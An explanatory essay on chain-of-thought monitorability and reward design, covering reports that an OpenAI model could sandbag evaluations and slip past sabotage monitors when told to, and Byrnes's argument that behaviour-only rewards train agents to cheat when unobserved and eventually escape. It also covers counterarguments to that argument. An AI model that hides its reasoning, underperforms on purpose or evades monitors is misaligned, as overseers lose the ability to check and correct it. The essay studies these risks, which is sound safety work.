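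OpenAI's findings have become less reassuring over time. In late 2025, OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning at the largest scale then in use didn't meaningfully reduce monitorability. It also found that a small model that reasons for longer can match a larger model that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation a "monitorability tax". In early 2026, it published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. It considered this inability useful because a model that can't control its reasoning can't easily hide anything in it.

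GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has much more control over its reasoning. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports figures from the model's system card, the safety document published with it. OpenAI told models to change their reasoning in particular ways and measured how often they complied. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied in 60.9 per cent of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1 per cent and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7 per cent.

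OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra acknowledges that monitorability has decreased since GPT-5.6 Sol and that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected and could sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, so it thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. These results mostly come from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors. In OpenAI's wider alignment tests, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor.

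Mythos Preview had shown a smaller change in the same direction. Anthropic used SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. In runs with long reasoning, the success rate rose from about 0 per cent for earlier models to about 3.8 per cent for Mythos Preview.

The design of the network matters too. Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes its activations through some of the same layers repeatedly, so the model can compute more before it writes each token. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less worried about Astra than about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further until a model's reasoning was completely opaque. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

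By November, OpenAI expected models to keep getting harder to monitor through their reasoning as they became more intelligent. Its paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two indirect measures, which OpenAI calls imperfect: how well a model solves problems without written reasoning and how well it can control the reasoning it writes. Models that had learned to predict text better during their initial training could do more without written reasoning, and some architecture changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase a model's control over its written reasoning. In December, the British government's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that it had found in its own tests that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable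 were weakening.

Even informative reasoning can mislead the model that reads it. Exame describes a simulation by the same institute in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19 per cent of them when it saw only the actions, and 51 per cent when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI did not publish the number of records or explain why the monitor missed more, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The institute warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. In other published tests, reading the reasoning helped monitors find problems they had missed in the actions.

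OpenAI has responded by adding checks to the training process. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) stated that the company measures monitorability during training and before deployment. These measurements can also detect damage from causes other than grading, which a ban on grading can't prevent.

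### The case for shaping some reasoning

A complete ban on grading reasoning would also have a drawback, because a model that learns only from final answers may drift into reasoning that nobody can follow. For example, DeepSeek's R1 mixed languages as it reasoned. DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language, which made the reasoning easier to read but the model slightly less accurate.

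Shaping might also improve the model's goals. When developers reward only actions, they can't tell whether the model acted well for a good reason. If the model uses its written reasoning to decide what to do, changing that reasoning could change why it acts. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI tried a version of this in *Deliberative Alignment* (2024). They taught a model to recall and apply written safety rules by having it imitate examples of such reasoning. During the reinforcement learning that followed, they hid the reasoning from the model that graded safety, to avoid rewarding deceptive reasoning.

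Developers who shape reasoning can limit the risk by doing so early in training, when the model knows less about its situation, and only on a few kinds of task. They can also reinforce reasoning that the model already sometimes produces instead of rewriting it, and reserve shaping for important aims, such as teaching the model what to care about. But none of this guarantees that the reasoning will stay faithful. One commenter on Redwood Research's review points out that even imitation may teach a model that its reasoning should look nice.

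The case for rewarding written reasoning is strongest for readability. Unlike a penalty for describing a plan, a reward for staying in one language gives a model no direct reason to hide the plan, because it can describe the plan in that language and still get the full reward. A language model asked to grade "clarity" might also penalize disturbing content, so a simple rule like DeepSeek's is safer. Developers could also use Redwood Research's test for accidental grading here, by changing what the reasoning describes without changing the language and checking that the reward stays the same.

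## Whether rewarding thoughts gives an agent better goals

Rewarding an agent's beliefs, activations or reasoning might stop it from fooling its sensors and also change what it wants. This matters because an agent that behaves well only to avoid penalties may act very differently once it is sure nobody will notice.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies AI designs modelled on the human brain, argued in 2025 that almost every reward function in the research literature will eventually lead to scheming, meaning that the agent pretends to cooperate while secretly looking for a chance to escape human control. He thinks a reward that depends partly on the agent's thoughts might avoid this, and that people already have innate rewards of this kind.

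### From "don't do it" to "don't get caught"

In *Reward Function Design*, an overview from December 2025, Byrnes calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on externally visible actions and the state of the world. He took the name from the school of psychology that studied behaviour and ignored thoughts and feelings. A video game score and the score a reward model gives to a chatbot's answer are both behaviorist rewards.

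With such a reward, a penalty for stealing also penalizes getting caught, because the agent receives it only when somebody notices. Suppose the robot vacuum cleaner's owner gives it 1 point for each room that looks clean and a bonus of 0.2 if it finishes early. Sweeping dust under the rug saves enough time to earn the bonus, but the robot gets −1 for the room if the owner sees it do this. The owner watches 90 per cent of the time.

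A robot that never uses the rug averages 1 point per room, and one that always uses it averages 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 1.2 = −0.78. A robot that uses it only when the owner is out averages 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1.2 = 1.02, so training favours it over the honest robot. This advantage would shrink if the owner watched more often, but it would disappear only if the owner always watched.

The robot also has to know when the owner is out. It loses 2 points each time it mistakenly uses the rug in front of the owner, so the strategy scores higher than staying honest only if the robot makes this mistake in fewer than about 1.1 per cent of the rooms the owner watches.

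Byrnes argues that training favours the simpler of two rules only when the evidence doesn't favour either. "Never use the rug" is simpler than "use the rug only when nobody is watching", but the agent has seen that undetected cheating is rewarded, which is evidence for the second rule. He points out that learning programs already handle such exceptions. MuZero, a game-playing program, can learn that touching a ghost in Pac-Man is bad unless the ghost has turned blue.

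Developers could also set traps, known as honeypots, in which the agent seems to have a chance to break the rules unseen but gets a penalty if it does. Byrnes recommends traps as a check on the agent but doesn't expect them to change its goals. He compares the agent to a prisoner whom the guards have caught and punished after several escape attempts. If a riot later left the gates open and the guards dead, the prisoner would still leave, because the punishments taught him which attempts fail but didn't stop him wanting to get out.

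The last step of the argument goes from small violations to escape. If an agent could secretly copy itself onto the internet, the copy could earn money, buy computing power and help the agent with almost any goal. Byrnes concedes that this isn't a proof, because training often fails to find the strategy with the highest reward.

Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026) conclude more cautiously in *Norms at a Price* that developers can't know they have achieved more than conditional compliance, where an agent complies whenever it might be observed. Training can score only observed behaviour, so no training example can separate such an agent from one that always complies. On this account, training favours neither agent. Byrnes thinks it favours the conditional one, because evaluators also give good scores to violations they fail to notice, such as dust under the rug in a tidy room.

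Training can make behaviour worse even when good and bad goals earn equal reward. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning made a model misbehave more often when unobserved, although the reward contained no error. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026), a position paper without new data, cites a model that had trained on tasks with exploitable rewards. When a visible grader rewarded answering, the model answered 29 per cent of harmful requests that it had learned to refuse, up from 0.7 per cent before it trained on those tasks. These results support the premise that good behaviour can come to depend on the grader, but they don't show that a model has formed a long-term plan to escape.

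### Whether the argument covers language models

Byrnes developed the argument with "brain-like" AI in mind, which nobody has built yet. Such a system would learn a model of the world, use it to plan, and learn from reward which plans to prefer. He extends the argument to future language models, provided most of their competence comes from reinforcement learning.

In his view, today's models get nearly all their abilities from imitating human text, and most people aren't ruthless. Reinforcement learning from human ratings adds little ability, and developers limit how far it can change the model. Without that limit, he says, the model would exploit its reward by producing harmless nonsense, such as the same word over and over. He is more worried about reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which has already produced models that lie and cheat. He expects the good habits from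 imitation to matter less as developers use more of this training.

*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, February 2026) extends this to artificial superintelligence (ASI). Byrnes asks the reader to imagine millions of language models sealed in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. To invent new sciences without outside help, as people did, the models would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. He argues that this selection would have to depend on whether the ideas achieve goals, and that over the centuries it would replace what the models had learned from people. In his view, either language models never get that far and another kind of AI does, or developers change language models until they also search for whatever achieves a goal. He expects ruthlessness by default in both cases.

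One commenter objects that people also make discoveries by pursuing goals, but their social instincts restrain them. A model that imitated people well enough might learn both the method of discovery and the restraint. Byrnes answers that language models are good at imitating what a person knows after a month of study, but not how the person learned it. Better models could refute this claim. His confidence that restraint will wear off depends on it, but the rest of his argument doesn't.

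### How people might get rewards from their own thoughts

Byrnes's alternative starts from a theory of the brain. As Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* explains, he divides it into a learning subsystem, which models the world and makes plans, and a steering subsystem, which guides what the learner comes to want. The steering subsystem contains innate reactions to things such as pain, food or the sight of a spider.

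An innate circuit can easily detect a spider in plain view, but not one that someone only believes is behind the sofa, because nothing in the person's current vision matches it. If only visible spiders caused a negative reward, people would learn to avoid it by closing their eyes, much as the robot learned to cover its lens. Byrnes suggests that the brain prevents this by training a predictor on the visible cases. The predictor takes activity in the learned model of the world as input, so it also responds to the thought of a spider and causes a real negative reward.

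He thinks compassion works in a similar way. Innate circuits in the brainstem respond to faces, voices and touch, and their signals train a detector for the presence of another person. The detector reads the world model much as a probe reads a language model's activations, so it also responds to the thought of someone else. Its weights change only while the senses confirm that someone is there, but it keeps working at other times. The thought of an absent friend in pain can therefore still cause a negative reward, and a person doesn't gradually learn that harming absent friends is fine.

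To show how rewarding thoughts differs from rewarding only behaviour, Byrnes imagines that an all-powerful being called Omega offers him a series of deals that nobody else would ever know about. On the first day he can put a speck of dust in a distant alien's eye to save 100,000 people from HIV, and he accepts. By the tenth day he can destroy a planet of happy aliens to get his spouse a small bubble tea. He would refuse, because the thought of the aliens' suffering would itself be unpleasant. That thought would not be unpleasant to an AI rewarded only for its behaviour.

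Pride is his other main example. People often imagine how they would look to friends or someone they admire, and he thinks this thought brings a small reward at once. A wish to impress a friend tomorrow gives a person a reason to plan and perhaps deceive. Pride rewards what the person is doing and thinking now, so it doesn't directly encourage such planning.

The theory is speculative. In his overview, Byrnes relies mostly on everyday examples and calls his explanation of the Omega case oversimplified. A commenter on his later work accepts that the brain might read its own world model for a task like moving an object from one place to another, but doubts that it does so for anything as complicated as other people's mental states. Even if the theory is right, human social drives are mixed evidence that the method gives an agent good goals, since Byrnes himself says they are less reliably kind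 than they seem in theory.

### A reader that misses some thoughts

How well a reward on thoughts works depends on how accurately the system reads them. In the rug example, suppose a probe detects 95 per cent of the robot's plans to use the rug and subtracts 1 point each time. When the owner is out, using the rug now earns 1.2 − 0.95 = 0.25 points on average, while honest cleaning still earns 1, so the robot no longer gains by using the rug in the owner's absence. But if the robot learns to plan in a form that the probe misses, using the rug earns 1.2 again.

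A commenter made this objection to Byrnes, arguing that rewarding an agent based on an imperfect reading of its thoughts also teaches it to follow the rules unless it can get away with breaking them. Byrnes partly agreed. He gave a fuller answer in February 2026 in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*. "Interpretability-in-the-loop" means that a reading of the model's internals feeds into its reward. He accepts the usual objection that such training makes the readings less reliable, and concludes that the straightforward version is almost certainly a bad idea for language models.

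He expects a brain-like system to be safer because it would store and update beliefs and desires separately. In his simplified model, the desire system gives each thought a value

V = w · x,

where x is the activity that represents the thought in the belief system. Errors in prediction change how the belief system produces x, and reward changes only w. The probe reads x. Reward can therefore make the robot like or dislike the thought "sweep the dust under the rug", but it can't directly rewrite that thought so that the probe no longer recognises it. A language model has no such separation. The same weights produce its knowledge and its choices, so training on the probe's score can change the activations that the probe reads.

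Byrnes corrected part of this argument later that month. If the belief system already contains one deceptive plan that the probe detects and another that it misses, the agent may try the undetected plan by chance, get a reward and repeat it. A plan that partly evades the probe could also earn some reward and lead to plans that evade it more fully. The separation removes the direct pressure to disguise thoughts but doesn't stop the agent from favouring thoughts that the probe misses. Byrnes still considers this approach much less obviously doomed than the same method in language models.

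His readers suggested ways to create a similar separation in a language model. Developers could apply the reward from the probe only to the parameters responsible for desires, but nobody knows whether a language model has such parameters. Developers could instead leave the weights unchanged and let training rewrite the model's prompt, which people can read at the end. Nobody scores the prompt for good intentions during training, so the model has no incentive to hide anything in it. This works only if the prompt stays in plain language and people understand it as well as the model does.

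### Curiosity also rewards internal states

A reward that depends on an agent's internal states doesn't necessarily make the agent safer, and curiosity rewards are an example. In one common version, an agent gets more reward for observations that its own model predicted badly, so two agents that see the same frame can get different rewards if only one of them expected it. Such rewards helped agents make progress in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which points are so rare that an agent without curiosity seldom finds any.

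Byrnes grants that curiosity makes the alignment problem harder and that his pessimistic argument applies to curiosity too. Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent has a similar drive, and it has no reason to care whether anyone's floor is clean. An owner who locked such a robot in a familiar room would be keeping it from its goal. Whether rewarding thoughts gives an agent better goals therefore depends on which thoughts the reward favours, and Byrnes hasn't yet explained in detail why his argument would fail for some of these rewards.

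### Could ordinary training remove the motive?

Rohin Shah, who favours MONA's one-step optimisation with an overseer's approval, disputes the word "doomed". Developers base rewards on what an agent did over a limited period, which is still short, so training should encourage a secret bid for power only if it increases the agent's reward within that period. Shah adds that this already limits the danger from ordinary training on outcomes.

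Byrnes thinks this stops being true once an agent can plan with a rich model of the world. His ten-year-old son, for example, has a 30-year career plan, three times as long as he has been alive. Byrnes rejects MONA mainly because he expects it to produce less capable agents. He also thinks it might accidentally create long-term desires, but he agreed with Shah that his argument shows only that this might happen.

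Paul Christiano had suggested that the reward function could become smarter along with the agent. Byrnes first objected that any AI assistants helping to judge the agent would make mistakes and might themselves scheme. Shah replied that the assistants don't have to be perfect, only good enough that the agent can't systematically exploit them. Developers could start with a trustworthy person and use each trustworthy assistant to help oversee the next.

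The rug example supports Shah on this point. If better cameras let the owner see 99 per cent of what the robot does, the robot can gain from the rug only if it mistakes a watched room for an unwatched one less than about 0.1 per cent of the time. A better evaluator also makes that mistake more likely, because it is harder for the robot to tell when it is unwatched. So honest behaviour can be the best strategy even though the evaluator misses some of what the robot does.

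Byrnes rewrote this part of his argument in response. He accepts that good assistants might keep the agent from moving very far towards scheming, but still thinks it would want to escape if it were certain of success. He compares the agent to a small child who enjoys climbing trees and sincerely says he would like to climb the world's highest mountain, even though he can't. This leaves a narrower dispute about whether an agent that has hardly ever profited from cheating would still form the general wish. Neither offers an experiment that settles it.

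A commenter on *Reward Function Design* would avoid the question by making agents averse to risk, an idea he credits to William MacAskill. The agent values resources w as

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where a larger α means more aversion to risk. With α = 1 and w in dollars, a certain payment of $2 is worth about 0.86. An attempted takeover with an 80 per cent chance of unlimited wealth and a 20 per cent chance of nothing is worth at most 0.8, so the agent prefers the payment. Developers wouldn't have to read its thoughts or know what it wants the money for. They would still have to make sure that it had really become averse to risk, since an agent that only acted that way in training would earn the same reward.

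### Reward as a way of shaping the agent

Byrnes's argument is easy to confuse with the claim that agents come to want reward itself. The AI researcher Alex Turner rejected that claim in 2022 with the slogan that reward is not the optimisation target. He was referring to methods that update a policy directly, such as the update used with decoupled approval. In these methods, the reward controls how strongly training reinforces an action, but the update formula does not give the agent the goal of increasing its reward. Turner therefore describes reward as carving habits of thought into the agent.

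Suppose someone presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot is probably thinking about the rubbish at the time, so the update strengthens thoughts about finding and moving rubbish. If the robot later learns about the button, it has no obvious reason to press it. Pressing it might even make the robot care about buttons instead of rubbish. Turner adds that evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but most people don't make that their main aim.

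The formal results on tampering concern agents defined to choose the policy with the highest expected reward, as the idealised agent AIXI does. Turner agrees that AIXI would seize control of its reward, but doubts that real trained systems work that way. Even where tampering would raise an agent's reward, training may not have produced an agent that looks for such opportunities.

Turner now considers it more likely than he did in 2022 that a model will seek reward for its own sake, because language models learn about reward before reinforcement learning starts, and training could then strengthen thoughts about getting it. He still predicts that this won't arise spontaneously. To count as a reward optimiser in his sense, an agent would have to reliably choose getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. A model that hard-codes the answers to a test may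 just have learned a bad way to complete tasks.

Most of this doesn't undermine Byrnes's argument, which can start with an agent that wants to write a good scientific paper rather than one that wants reward. If checking whether anyone is watching and then cutting a corner has often led to reward, Turner's account also predicts that training will strengthen that habit. The two disagree more about whether the agent will keep its early values. Turner expects those values to resist later changes, in the way that people avoid addictive drugs they would enjoy. Byrnes accepts the example but thinks an AI can't avoid its evaluators' mistakes as a person can avoid a first cigarette, so those mistakes will shape what it learns.

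Turner's account also suggests another reason Byrnes would refuse to destroy the aliens. He may have learned long ago to value other people's welfare, and that value may now guide his choice even if the thought of the aliens brings no new negative reward.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, replied in the comments that Turner had overstated his case. Ngo agreed that good habits of thought are the real aim, but thought that better reward functions, including ones that depend on activations, were a very good way to produce them, and that developers have few other ways. Turner answered that he had little idea how to improve a reward in a way that would improve the agent's thinking, because nobody knows which rewards produce which thoughts. A probe might help developers find out, but if it also supplies the reward, they need some other evidence that the thinking has changed.

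### Choosing what to reward

A history-based reward still depends only on behaviour. A fuller record makes violations harder to hide, but two agents that produce the same history for different reasons get the same reward. The proof that a suitable history-based reward exists guarantees that the best policy does the task, but it does not establish why an agent follows that policy.

Byrnes also wants agents to care about how they reach a goal as well as the final result, and rewarding histories can help with this. For example, he describes an agent that judges each plan partly by how well it fits the idea that people remain in control. If a robot locked its owner out for the afternoon, cleaned and then unlocked the door, a reward on the final state could still be high, but a reward on the history can penalise locking the owner out. However, the agent has to recognise which of its plans leave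 people in control, so the designer also needs to find that concept among the agent's beliefs.

A belief-based reward usually depends on thoughts about the result. If the robot gets reward for believing that the floor is clean, it has no reason to cover its lens but may have a good reason to lock the owner out. A reward closer to pride would depend on what the robot believes it is doing, such as helping or deceiving the owner. Following Byrnes's account of compassion, a designer could update the reader that detects these beliefs only on cases where people had checked the truth, and keep it fixed otherwise.

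Written reasoning is harder to classify, because a model may use the text to think but also produces it as visible output. If the text doesn't determine what the model does, rewarding good intentions in it only rewards behaviour. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* cites an agent that, under pressure from a monitor, stopped mentioning its cheating in its reasoning but kept cheating. On Turner's view, rewarding good intentions in the text could still help if it happened early, while the model used the text to decide what to do and before it had learned to hide anything. Ngo's reply suggests treating such a reward as one imperfect tool among several.

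One of Byrnes's readers has proposed a toy experiment that could begin to test these views. An agent would learn to use some information but not other information, like a programmer who sometimes sees the hidden tests but shouldn't use them. Researchers would then vary the reward, for instance by penalising activations that initially accompany misuse, and measure how quickly the agent starts to cheat. Byrnes thinks theory has to come first, because a search through possible rewards is useful only if some of them lead to good agents. He also warns that a reward that works in a simulation may fail outside it. For example, an AI might learn to feel compassion for the AIs it trained with but not for people.
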